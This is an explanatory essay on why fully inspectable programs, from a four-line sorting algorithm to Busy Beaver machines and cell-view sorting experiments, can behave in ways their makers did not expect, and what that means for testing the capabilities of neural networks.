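# Hidden Capabilities in Simple Programs, and What They Imply for Judging AI Systems

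## What it means to know a program's parts but not its behaviour

A computer program is a list of instructions. Someone who has read the whole list knows all the program's parts, but often doesn't know what the program will do. Programmers and biologists have reported simple, fully inspectable systems that did things their makers neither programmed nor expected. The dispute over how far instructions determine what a machine can do is older than the electronic computer. Ada Lovelace took it up in 1843, writing about a calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. Artificial neural networks have made it a practical matter, because the engineers who build one can read every component and still have to run tests to learn what it can do.

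The parts of a system are the things its builder could list, such as lines of code, genes and the links between them, or the numerical weights of a network. A capability is anything the system can do under some input or condition, whether or not anyone has seen it. Even when a program is only four lines long, someone can know all its parts without knowing all its capabilities.

### A sorting program that looks wrong

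Sorting is a standard early exercise in programming: take a row of numbers, which programmers call an array, and put them in order. Stanley Fung (2021), in *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?*, a short paper from the University of Leicester, gave an algorithm for the job (a finite list of exact steps) that is about as brief as such a thing can be. Put into words, it runs:

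```
go through every position i, from first to last
    for each i, go through every position j, from first to last
        if the number at i is smaller than the number at j
            exchange them
```

Both i and j visit every position, so the program makes nine comparisons for three numbers and n² for n numbers. It looks wrong because most people picture i to the left of j. Swapping whenever the left number is smaller should then move large numbers left and put the row in descending order, if it puts it in any order at all.

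Fung found the algorithm by accident while making up faulty sorting programs. He started with exchange sort, a known method in which j visits only the positions to the right of i, and the numbers at i and j are swapped if the one at i is larger. Exchange sort puts the numbers in ascending order. When he let j visit every position instead, he was shocked to find that the program sorted them in descending order. Reversing the inequality gives the version above, which sorts in ascending order. In his *Addendum to "Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?"*, a web page of replies to readers, Fung guesses that people who see exchange sort beside his altered copy think either that the extra comparisons change nothing or that they jumble the row beyond sorting. He had expected the jumble himself.

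Here is what the upward version does to the row 2, 3, 1.

| Pass | Swaps | Row after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 2 with 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| i = 2 | 2 with 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| i = 3 | 1 with 2, then 2 with 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Working through the passes like this is a simulation, which means carrying out the steps in order while keeping track of the state. The state is everything that determines what happens next, which here is the order of the numbers and the current values of i and j. Two of the three passes only bring the row back to where it started, so they do little to build the reader's confidence.

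A simulation settles only one case, so Fung covers all of them with an invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. The invariant is that after pass i, the first i numbers are in ascending order and the largest number in the whole row is at position i.

The first pass makes this true because it swaps every larger number it finds into position 1, which ends up holding the largest. Suppose the statement holds after pass i, and call the number at position i + 1 *x*. The next pass compares *x* with the numbers at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and swaps it with the first one that is larger. Now *x* is in its proper place, and the number it displaced is at position i + 1. That number is no larger than the one that was to its right, so the next comparison swaps those two (or leaves them, if they are equal). This continues, with each number moving one place to the right, until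 the largest number of all moves from position i to position i + 1. No later number in the row is larger, so the rest of the pass changes nothing. If *x* already ties with the largest number, no swap occurs and the statement still holds. After the last pass, the statement covers the entire row.

The result is no longer surprising once you understand the proof. The first pass needlessly moves the largest number to the front, and every later pass is insertion sort, the method many people use to arrange a hand of cards. After the first pass, swaps happen only when j is to the left of i, where the inequality that looked backwards is correct. Fung reports that he kept making the same mistake when he ran the program in his head and noticed it only when he traced the steps on paper.

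A person can know that these four lines sort, and why, without having worked out their other consequences, though. Fung proves that the program takes six swaps on the row 1, 2, 3, 4, which is already sorted, but only three on 4, 1, 2, 3. The row 3, 4, 2, 1 takes seven, although four numbers form only six pairs that could be out of order.

Some readers mistook Fung's program for bubble sort and told Fung that there was nothing surprising about it. Bubble sort follows a local rule, which consults only a small part of the state close to where it acts. It compares only neighbouring positions and leaves an already sorted row alone. Fung's program puts 1, 2, 3, 4 out of order and then sorts it again, so these readers predicted the final result correctly but got the steps wrong. In a second web page, *Why everybody misremembered bubble sort??*, Fung attributes the mistake to remembering how code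 looks instead of the principle behind it, and points out that programs that look alike can behave differently.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Lovelace translated a memoir by Luigi Menabrea on Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a general calculating machine controlled by punched cards. In the notes she added, as reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, she denied that the engine could originate anything and wrote, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." People often repeat this with an added "only", which turns a description of what the engine can do into a limit. In the neighbouring sentences she does limit what the engine can originate, denying it any power of anticipating mathematical truths.

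Lovelace thought that people could give the engine its orders without knowing what would come of them. In the preceding note she observed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, provided we knew the series of operations. We might even invent mathematical series, set the engine to work on them and get "numerical results which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. She also thought that only building the engine and seeing what it did would satisfy everyone about whether it could follow mathematical analysis to its full extent.

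A century later, Turing (1950) considered a variant of her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he did too little calculation to decide what to expect, or did it hurriedly, assuming that one voltage was the same as another, and had forgotten the assumption by the time the experiment was over. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rests on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment. Working out those consequences takes effort and can teach a person something new.

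Turing expected a critic to object that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from his own creative act and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the surprise comes from a machine, a book or a man.

Turing's reply works against anyone who claims to foresee everything he has ordered a machine to do, but it is much weaker against Lovelace, who made no such claim. In *What got lost in translation*, Delacroix asks what was lost when Turing turned her statement about originating into a question about surprise. Fung's program suggests that one loss was the difference between the two, because it astonished the man who wrote it, yet nobody would say that it originated anything. Turing also said that his own surprises came from careless arithmetic, so a more patient engineer with the same circuit diagram would have had fewer of them.

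Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a harder case, a small program he had put on the Manchester computer using 1,000 units of storage. Given any sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. The observer in this case sees the program's answers but not its parts. Someone with the program's listing could slowly work out any answer by hand.

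### Four claims about unexpected behaviour

A report that a program did something unexpected can mean any of four things, and writers often switch between them.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour is unwritten, meaning no single rule in the system states it, though it follows from the rules together. For example, no line of Fung's program mentions ascending order or inserting a number among those already sorted. Nearly every program longer than a line or two has unwritten behaviour, so the claim is usually true but seldom informative by itself.

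Behaviour is unpredicted if the builders or experts did not foresee it. Calling behaviour unpredicted is therefore a claim about particular people at a particular time, and the evidence for it is historical, such as what they expected and whether anyone wrote it down beforehand. By his own account, Fung did not foresee his program's behaviour, but someone else may have, since readers soon found earlier copies of the code online.

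A stronger claim is that nobody could have predicted the behaviour without running the system. A failed prediction is no evidence for this, because the person may have been hurried, as Turing was, or may have pictured i on the wrong side of j. The claim needs an argument that the process is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method much shorter than running it can find the outcome. A short proof of the outcome refutes the claim, and Fung's proof takes about a page. It holds for a row of a million numbers, on which the program would need a trillion comparisons.

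The remaining claim is that the behaviour amounts to competence, the ability to reach a target state despite obstacles or disturbances. The idea goes back to James (1918), who compared iron filings with Romeo in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890. If a card covers a magnet's poles, the filings press against the card for ever, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet. James proposed the pursuit of ends by chosen means as the mark of mentality, and held that in an intelligent agent the idea of the end helps to bring the action about. Later writers have defined intelligence as reaching the same end by different means, without requiring that the system have an idea of the end. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024), which reports experiments that put obstacles in the way of sorting programs, cites James for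 this definition. It uses "goal" to mean only an end state that a system can to some degree reach despite obstacles.

James also described how physiologists tested for it. When an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. That could be only a triggered response, so the experimenter amputates the right foot. Often the frog then wipes the acid off with its left foot. James left open whether this proved the presence of mind, but it is a sound method to damage the machinery and see whether the same result arrives by another route.

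Fung's program does badly on such a test. If the last swap in the table fails, the 2 and the 3 stay where they are. No comparisons remain that could correct the order, so the program stops at 1, 3, 2. If the first swap fails instead, the row still comes out sorted, but only because the first pass was doing nothing useful. Nothing in the four lines checks whether a swap took place or tries again. The program's behaviour isn't written in its code, and its author failed to predict it, but a page of reasoning was enough to foresee it, and it shows little that could be called competence.

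Claims of competence also need to be checked against a null model, a comparison system that lacks the supposed cause and is used to measure how often the effect occurs without it. Suppose an observer sees a program turn 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3 and concludes that it can sort. A program that shuffled three numbers at random would do the same one time in six. With ten different numbers, the chance falls to one in 3,628,800, so a single success is strong evidence.

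### Why the question arises for neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program whose output depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts step by step, usually using examples. The code for the procedure can be short, and anyone who has the weights can print them all. But a reader cannot tell from the code or the weights whether the trained network can translate Finnish or find a flaw in a piece of software. Developers find out by testing it on those tasks.

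Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment and gets one only with a struggle. He also addressed the apparent paradox that learning can change a machine's rules even though those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed, while learning changes lesser rules that hold only for a time. In a modern network, the training code roughly corresponds to the fixed rules and the weights to the changing ones.

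You cannot tell from any single weight in a network that the network can translate Finnish. "Nobody programmed it to do that" is therefore true of almost everything a network does, and a tester learns very little from it. Testers can check the record to see whether the developers failed to forecast an ability, but they need an experiment to find out whether it survives a reworded request or a broken tool. It is hardest to settle whether some analysis of the weights could have replaced the test. Fung could replace testing with a proof for a four-line program, but nobody has a proof of that kind for the abilities of a network with billions of weights.

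## What mathematics says about predicting a program from its rules

Fung's proof settles what one four-line program does. It would be far more useful to have a method that could tell from any program's text alone whether the program had a certain behaviour. Two theorems, one from the 1930s and one from 1953, rule out such a method for nearly every question about behaviour. They still allow proofs about particular programs, such as Fung's, though people sometimes cite them as if they showed that nobody can know what a particular program will do.

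### The halting theorem

A program halts if it finishes instead of running forever. You can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But you can't confirm that a program never halts by running it, because a program that has taken a billion steps may still stop at the next one. The halting problem is to find one method that, given the text of any program and any input, always correctly determines whether the program halts on that input.

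Suppose someone has written this method as a program named *halts*. Anyone could then write another program, *contrary*, whose input p is the text of a program:

```
contrary(p):
    use halts to find out whether program p halts on the input p
    if the answer is yes, loop for ever
    if the answer is no, stop
```

When *contrary* runs with its own text as input, it loops forever if *halts* outputs yes and stops if *halts* outputs no. Either output is wrong, so no program can do what *halts* is supposed to do.

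Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing, but the problem he addressed in 1936 was slightly different, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. His machines printed the digits of real numbers, so a machine that worked properly never stopped. He proved that no machine could determine which machines worked properly.

The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program and every input. It doesn't rule out finding the answer for a particular program, which is often easy. For example, Fung's program halts because it makes a fixed number of comparisons. A method can also be right about a great many programs if it can answer "don't know" about the others. Questions with a time limit can be answered too, since anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long.

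The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A deterministic machine with finitely many possible states must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so anyone who watched it for long enough would find out which. But a memory of a million on-off components has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so the wait could be far too long to be practical.

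### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result about halting to every property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No method can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

The proof shows that any such method could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose, for example, that a checker could tell whether any given program returns n² for every number n. To find out whether program *a* halts on input *i*, someone could write a new program, *t*, which takes a number n, runs *a* on *i*, discards the result and then returns n². If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* returns n² for every n. If *a* runs forever, *t* never returns anything. The checker's result for *t* would therefore show whether *a* halts on *i*, which no checker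 can determine for every *a* and *i*.

The same argument works for any behaviour besides squaring that a never-ending program lacks. If a never-ending program has the behaviour, the argument works for the absence of that behaviour.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as how many lines it has. Many programming languages use this by making programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds, so that a tool can rule out certain errors by reading the code. A tool can also reject every program it can't verify, so that it never passes a faulty program but rejects some good ones. And if a squaring program only has to be right for the numbers 1 to 100, with a minute allowed for each, a hundred runs are enough to check it.

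### Machines that pass every test until one

Most programs have to work for more inputs than anyone can try, so testers try some and extrapolate to the rest. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram examined how this extrapolation fails in programs so small that he could list and run all of them. He has studied simple programs for nearly half a century and designs the Wolfram Language.

Most of Wolfram's examples are Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With three states and two symbols, the table has only six entries. Wolfram put a number n on the tape in binary, ran the machine until its head moved to the right of its starting point, and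 read the number left on the tape.

One machine with three states seems to compute n + 1. It does so for every input from 0 to 6, but turns 7 into 9. Other machines follow an apparent pattern for more inputs before deviating from it.

| States | Correct for | First wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 9 for input 7 |
| 3 | 0 to 14 | 20 for input 15 |
| 4 | 0 to 62 | 72 for input 63 |

In binary, 7 is 111, 15 is 1111 and 63 is 111111. Adding 1 to such a number means carrying a 1 past every digit. On most inputs, the machine that fails at 7 moves its head left, carrying if necessary, and then moves it back right without changing anything. When the input ends in 111, the head makes a few extra moves on the way back and writes wrong digits.

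Someone who tested the four-state machine on 0, 1, 2 and so on would see sixty-three correct answers in a row. Those results don't limit what the machine does with 63. To predict that from the tests, the tester also needs a premise about how the machine's behaviour on one input relates to its behaviour on another.

Random sampling can supply one such premise. The machine that fails at 7 also fails at 15, 23 and every later number that is one less than a multiple of 8. It is correct from 0 to 6, but a tester who picked large numbers at random would hit an error about one time in eight, and would have roughly a 1 in 800 chance of finding none in fifty tries. The result holds only for inputs drawn in the same way, and Wolfram warns that a fault may occur only on inputs that random samples rarely or never include.

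Knowing the whole class of machines also helps. No three-state machine that begins by computing n + 1 makes its first mistake after input 15. If Wolfram is right that 8,934 three-state machines never make a mistake, then any three-state machine that passes the tests from 0 to 15 is correct for every input. The corresponding limits are 3 for two states and 63 for four.

No formula can give such limits for every number of states. A machine could receive n, run some other program for n steps and answer n + 1 unless that program has halted by then. It would make its first mistake when n reaches the number of steps the other program takes to halt, so a formula for the latest possible first mistake would solve the halting problem.

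Besides machines that give wrong sums, Wolfram found one that works normally until input 42 and then uses more and more tape forever, and another that enters an endless loop at input 151.

### Proofs and irreducibility

Seventeen two-state machines compute n + 1 for every n, and they fall into three classes by how they work. Wolfram gives a proof for each class. He writes the machine's table as a set of axioms about strings of symbols. He then only has to show that the machine changes a 0 followed by m ones into a 1 followed by m zeros, which is what adding 1 does to the end of a binary number. Software derives this for all m by induction. It proves the case with no ones, then proves that if the statement holds for some m, it also holds for m + 1. The finite proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could not do.

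Proof is also possible for some programs that look disordered. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once, each following a fixed rule based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Wolfram looked for ones that turn a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. One candidate makes complicated patterns that settle down after an irregular number of steps, and a plot of those numbers isn't enough to show that it always will. But the pattern's white outer edge can only stay put or move left, and it could stop for good only if the pattern inside died out, which can't happen. The edge therefore keeps moving left until it has removed the whole pattern, so the doubling always succeeds. Wolfram tested a different candidate for every n up to 100,000 and found no errors, but he has no proof that it always works.

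Wolfram attributes such surprises to computational irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut for working out a program's outcome. But he says every irreducible process has "pockets of computational reducibility", or predictable features. He regards proving results like the one about the white edge as finding such a pocket.

His evidence supports a weaker claim. His list of machines shows that some pass many tests and then fail, and he has proofs that others never fail. But he doesn't prove that any of the faulty adding machines is irreducible. For the one that fails at 7, he gives a formula for the position and size of its errors. Although nobody predicted this machine's behaviour, a person with a pencil can use the formula to work out its answer to any input without running it.

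Wolfram generalises from these examples to other programs using his Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that nearly every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other, and hence that irreducibility is everywhere. He finds this conjecture plausible after decades of studying small programs, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would need exact definitions of terms such as "obviously simple". He also applies the principle to trained neural networks, comparing them to trained wild animals, about which one can never be sure, but the essay contains no experiment on a network.

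He also argues that a program wouldn't be worth running if we could completely foresee its behaviour. That is true of the complete behaviour, but people usually want to foresee only one property of it. For example, we can know that Fung's program will sort any row and still need to run it to sort a particular one.

### Simple rules that can carry out any computation

We have firmer evidence that very simple rules can be as powerful as any computer. Turing described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates that machine. The halting theorem applies to any machine it might imitate, so no method can predict everything the universal machine will do. Some systems with much simpler rules are also universal.

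Rule 110 is a cellular automaton with a single row of black and white cells. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black. A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay the same. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. That row must repeat a fixed pattern for ever on either side of the part that encodes the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Turing machines that need such a background "weak".

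Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. John Conway and others showed how to build a computer out of patterns in this grid, using streams of small moving patterns called gliders as signals. So no method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

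Universality describes what the rules make possible, but many starting patterns are still easy to predict. A single glider on an empty grid reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so we can calculate without running the game that it will have moved a million cells after four million steps.

The philosopher Mark Bedau used the Game of Life to illustrate what he called weak emergence. By his 1997 definition, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the small-scale rules and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. Calling a state weakly emergent therefore means that there is no shortcut to deriving it, which is a stronger claim than saying that the rules don't explicitly state it.

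Bedau's definition is hard to apply because people can rarely show that no shortcut exists, only that they haven't found one. The doubling automaton with the white edge would have looked weakly emergent to anyone who had only plotted how long it took to settle. Yet a few sentences of argument are enough to establish its success without simulation. Bedau can reply that the success was never weakly emergent and that observers were mistaken. That keeps the definition consistent, but in most cases we still can't tell whether it applies.

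### How far proof has got with five and six states

The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, measures how difficult small programs can be. S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether any such machine halts, because a machine that is still running after S(n) steps will run forever. Therefore, no program can compute S(n) for all n.

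The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case entirely hopeless, but Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The following year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that an online collaboration, mostly of people with no academic affiliation, proved it in 2024.

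There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table. The collaborators skipped duplicates that differ only in the names of their states or in table entries they never reach, which left 181,385,789 machines. They then wrote *deciders*, programs that each recognise some family of machines and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown" for a given machine. None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop. A computer taking a trillion steps a second would need over 10^32 years to reach the loop, so Blanchard and colleagues know about it only because someone found a shortcut through the chaos.

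Whether some of the unsettled six-state machines halt depends on hard problems in arithmetic. The problem for one of them, called Antihydra, involves a list of numbers that starts with 8. If a number is even, the next is 3/2 times it; if it is odd, the next is found by multiplying it by 3, subtracting 1 and halving the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if the odd numbers in the list ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A probabilistic analysis puts the chance of that below one in 10^224,394,394, but nobody has proved that it never happens. Blanchard and colleagues caution that bad probabilistic models can predict that a machine is certain to halt even when it has already been proved never to halt.

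Shortcuts exist even for Antihydra. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes its tape as two blocks of 1s and gives exact rules for how their lengths change. When the blocks contain a and 2b ones, a single rule replaces 2a + 3b² + 12b + 11 steps, which is over three million if b is 1,000. Someone can use these rules to skip nearly all of Antihydra's steps and still not know whether it ever stops.

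The same researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that finds such rules from a machine's run, without analysing its table, and then proves them. It found rules for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. The resulting problems resemble the Collatz problem, an unsolved question about a similar sequence. Conway proved in 1972 that no method can decide, for every rule in a broad family of this kind, whether a given starting number ever leads to 1. Dos Santos and colleagues note that his result doesn't rule out a proof for any of these machines.

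Sources give different counts of the six-state machines that remain unsettled. Dos Santos and colleagues give 1,094 for August 2026. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 on 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if machines known to be equivalent are counted separately. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of powers 10^10^10… in which the number of 10s is itself such a tower. Blanchard and colleagues, aware of what happened to Brady's prediction, predict that the value of S(6) will never be proved.

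Researchers have built a larger machine, with 748 states, that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. The halting theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs, but if ZF is consistent, it can't prove that this one runs for ever, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent ZF can't prove its own consistency.

### What a verified program guarantees

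Formal verification means proving that a program meets an exact statement of what it should do, called a specification, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. The theorems of Turing and Rice don't prevent this, because people who verify programs can choose to write ones that are easy to reason about. A tool called T2 has even proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers, which were written for practical use, always finish.

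The five-state Busy Beaver proof is a verified piece of software. Earlier work was harder to check. Brady settled his last four-state cases by reading long printouts until he was satisfied that none would stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that he claimed left only 43 five-state machines unsolved, but other people struggled to check its roughly 6,000 lines of undocumented code. In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor known as mxdys released a version in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. This version includes a proof that its deciders are correct whenever they give an answer. Coq then runs the verified deciders on all 181,385,789 machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

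A reader who trusts Coq can skip the tens of thousands of lines of proof, but still has to check that the main theorem and its definitions mean what they should. Blanchard and colleagues put these in a separate file of 121 lines. The proof also assumes one axiom, that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input. Coq itself could contain an error, so experts examined the proof to check that it didn't exploit one.

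The proof covers every two-symbol, five-state machine started on a blank tape. It doesn't establish what those machines do on other tapes, and Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether any of them is universal. A verified program's guarantee is similarly limited to the inputs and conditions named in its specification. The specification can also be wrong because, as Wolfram observes, people can make mistakes when they formalize what they want. Such mistakes are unlikely for something as simple as n + 1, but nobody has written an exact specification of a good translation from Finnish.

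Fung's proof doesn't apply when swaps fail, so someone would have to work out or test what a sorting program does on a machine where some numbers can't be moved.

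## Sorting programs that meet obstacles

Zhang and colleagues studied what sorting programs do when some of the numbers can't move. Their preprint came out in December 2023, and the journal *Adaptive Behavior* published the paper in 2024. They report that the programs coped with the damage better than standard versions did, and that some temporarily gave up progress to get around a defect. The results below come from the preprint. Readers can work out several of them by hand, and one conflicts with the preprint's stated rules.

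### Why they chose sorting

Michael Levin, who led the work at Tufts University, is interested in how living tissue reaches the right shape. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial features, for example, the features move to their correct positions as the animal turns into a frog. But a tadpole's cells are so complicated that any surprising ability might come from a mechanism nobody has discovered yet. Zhang and colleagues wanted a system that could not contain such a mechanism, so they chose sorting programs, which are short, fully visible and familiar to computer science students. Arranging numbers from smallest to largest also resembles arranging organs from head to tail.

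They dropped two common assumptions about sorting. One is that a central controller sees the whole row and moves the numbers. The other is that every move succeeds.

### A rule for every number

In cell-view sorting, each number in the row is a cell that runs its own copy of a rule. Zhang and colleagues wrote cell-view versions of three textbook algorithms.

| Algorithm | Central controller | Cell view |
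|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | Goes along the row swapping neighbours that are out of order, and repeats until none are | A cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is the smaller, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger |
| Insertion sort | Takes the next number and moves it left to its place among those already sorted | A cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is the smaller, but only once the cells to its left are in order |
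| Selection sort | Finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position | A cell has a target position, at first the left end. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger; otherwise its target moves one place right |

Each run started with 100 different numbers in random order, and the team repeated each experiment 100 times. In some runs they included one, two or three frozen cells, which fail to make the moves their rule requires. A movable frozen cell never starts a swap, but another cell can swap with it. An immovable one never changes position.

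The team counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one before it. Sortedness is the percentage of numbers without an error, and the first number always counts as correct. A row of 100 numbers with two errors has a sortedness of 98%.

### Every adjacent swap removes one inversion

All three cell-view versions sorted undamaged rows. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of swaps between the central and cell-view versions of bubble sort, or between those of insertion sort. Cell-view selection sort needed about 11 times as many swaps as the central version. When they counted comparisons too, the central versions of bubble and insertion sort took 1.5 and 2.03 times as many steps as the cell-view versions. Cell-view selection sort still took 1.17 times as many steps as the central version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cells stop making comparisons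 once they are in place, while a central controller keeps checking them.

The swap counts for bubble and insertion sort had to match because each swap removes exactly one inversion, which is a pair of numbers, adjacent or not, that stand in the wrong order. Suppose that *a* is immediately to the left of a smaller number *b*, and the two swap. Every other number stays to the left of both or to the right of both, so only the order of *a* and *b* changes. The swap therefore removes that one inversion and creates none.

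Bubble and insertion sort swap only neighbours that are out of order, so in either version they must make exactly as many swaps as the row had inversions at the start. A row of 100 has 4,950 pairs, and in a random row half of them are inversions on average, so the expected number of swaps is 2,475. The team reports averages of 2,448.8 for cell-view bubble sort and 2,482.8 for cell-view insertion sort.

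Selection sort can swap numbers that aren't next to each other. A central controller needs at most 99 swaps, because each one puts a number in its final place. In the cell-view version, a cell can reach its target and then be displaced by a smaller number. This version averaged 1,095.5 swaps.

### What an immovable cell does

The cell-view version of bubble sort left an average of 1.91 errors with one immovable frozen cell, 3.72 with two and 5.37 with three. The following calculation, which is not from the preprint, examines whether these results were predictable.

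In bubble sort, numbers move only by swapping with a neighbour, so none can get past an immovable cell. The cell splits the row into two parts, which the algorithm sorts separately. Errors can then occur only next to the immovable cell.

Suppose there are L numbers to the left of the frozen cell. Once they are in ascending order, there is an error on that side unless the frozen number is larger than all of them. Each of the L + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of no error is 1/(L + 1). If the frozen cell's position is random, L is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. The average chance of no error is therefore H/100, where

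H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.187.

The same is true of the right side. The expected number of errors is 2 − 2H/100, or about 1.90.

With two frozen cells there are four such sides. The parts are shorter, so the average chance of no error on a side rises to 0.0846. Multiplying 4 by (1 − 0.0846) gives 3.66, and adding 0.01 for the rare rows in which the frozen cells are adjacent gives 3.67. With three frozen cells there are six sides, the chance is 0.1129 and the correction is 0.03, so the same calculation gives 5.35.

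Selection sort did better because its swaps can jump over a frozen cell, so the other numbers can all get into order around it. If they do, a single frozen cell causes one error unless it is already in its correct place, which has a one in 100 chance.

| Immovable cells | Bubble sort, calculated | Bubble sort, reported | Selection sort, calculated | Selection sort, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
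| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.37 | 2.94 | 2.91 |

The differences are no larger than you would expect from 100 random rows. No rule mentions walls or separate parts, so these results are unwritten, but a person can predict them without running the program. They also show little competence, since bubble sort with one immovable cell ends with a fully sorted row only about once in 5,000 attempts.

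Zhang and colleagues report that every cell-view version left fewer errors than its central counterpart. With bubble sort and immovable cells, a central controller that kept making passes until no swap was possible would leave exactly the same row as the cell-view version, so the advantage can't come from giving each number its own rule. It must come from how the central version was programmed to stop or to react when a swap fails. The preprint lists the central version's steps but includes no rule for failed swaps.

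### A result that the rules don't allow

Movable frozen cells should cause bubble sort much less trouble. If two neighbours are out of order, either the smaller can start the swap by moving left or the larger can by moving right. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, an unaffiliated web demonstration of the study, gives the same rule. A pair therefore stays out of order only if both neighbours are frozen.

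One movable frozen cell therefore leaves no errors, two leave at most one, and three leave at most two. Two frozen cells can never pass each other, so they leave an error exactly when the left one is larger. If the experimenters choose the cells at random, this happens in half of all rows, so the average is 0.5 errors. With three frozen cells, there are two pairs of successive frozen cells, so the average is 1.

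Zhang and colleagues report averages of 0, 0.8 and 2.64. An average of 2.64 is impossible under the stated rules, because the maximum is 2. An average of 0.8 is possible, but if the frozen cells were random, the chance of getting 80 or more errors in 100 rows would be less than one in a billion.

The preprint doesn't explain the figure of 2.64. Some runs may have ended before the row had settled, or the code may handle frozen cells differently from how the text describes. The team put its code online, and pookaPlay keeps a copy of the repository in *ohm_cell*, so rerunning the experiment should resolve the discrepancy.

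The rule suggests why the cell-view version might tolerate movable frozen cells better than a centrally controlled version. Either of the two cells in a swap can start it, so the swap can still happen if one of them is frozen. If a central controller always treats the left-hand number as the one that moves, a single frozen cell can block the swap.

### Whether bubble sort backtracks

The study's most striking claim is about what it calls delayed gratification, a temporary fall in sortedness followed by a larger rise. It builds on James's comparison of the iron filings with Romeo, who will even move away from Juliet if that is how he can reach her. Zhang and colleagues scored each such episode as

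(later rise − earlier fall) ÷ earlier fall.

A fall of 10 percentage points followed by a rise of 15 scores 0.5. (A figure caption in the preprint leaves out the subtraction of 1, which would make every score higher by 1.) The average scores for two cell-view algorithms increased with the number of frozen cells.

| Frozen cells | Bubble sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
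| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet defective cells, so the backtracking isn't random. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

The row 2, 4, 1, 3 shows what a fall in sortedness can mean. It has no frozen cells, and bubble sort can only start by swapping 4 and 1.

| Row | Sortedness | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
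| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

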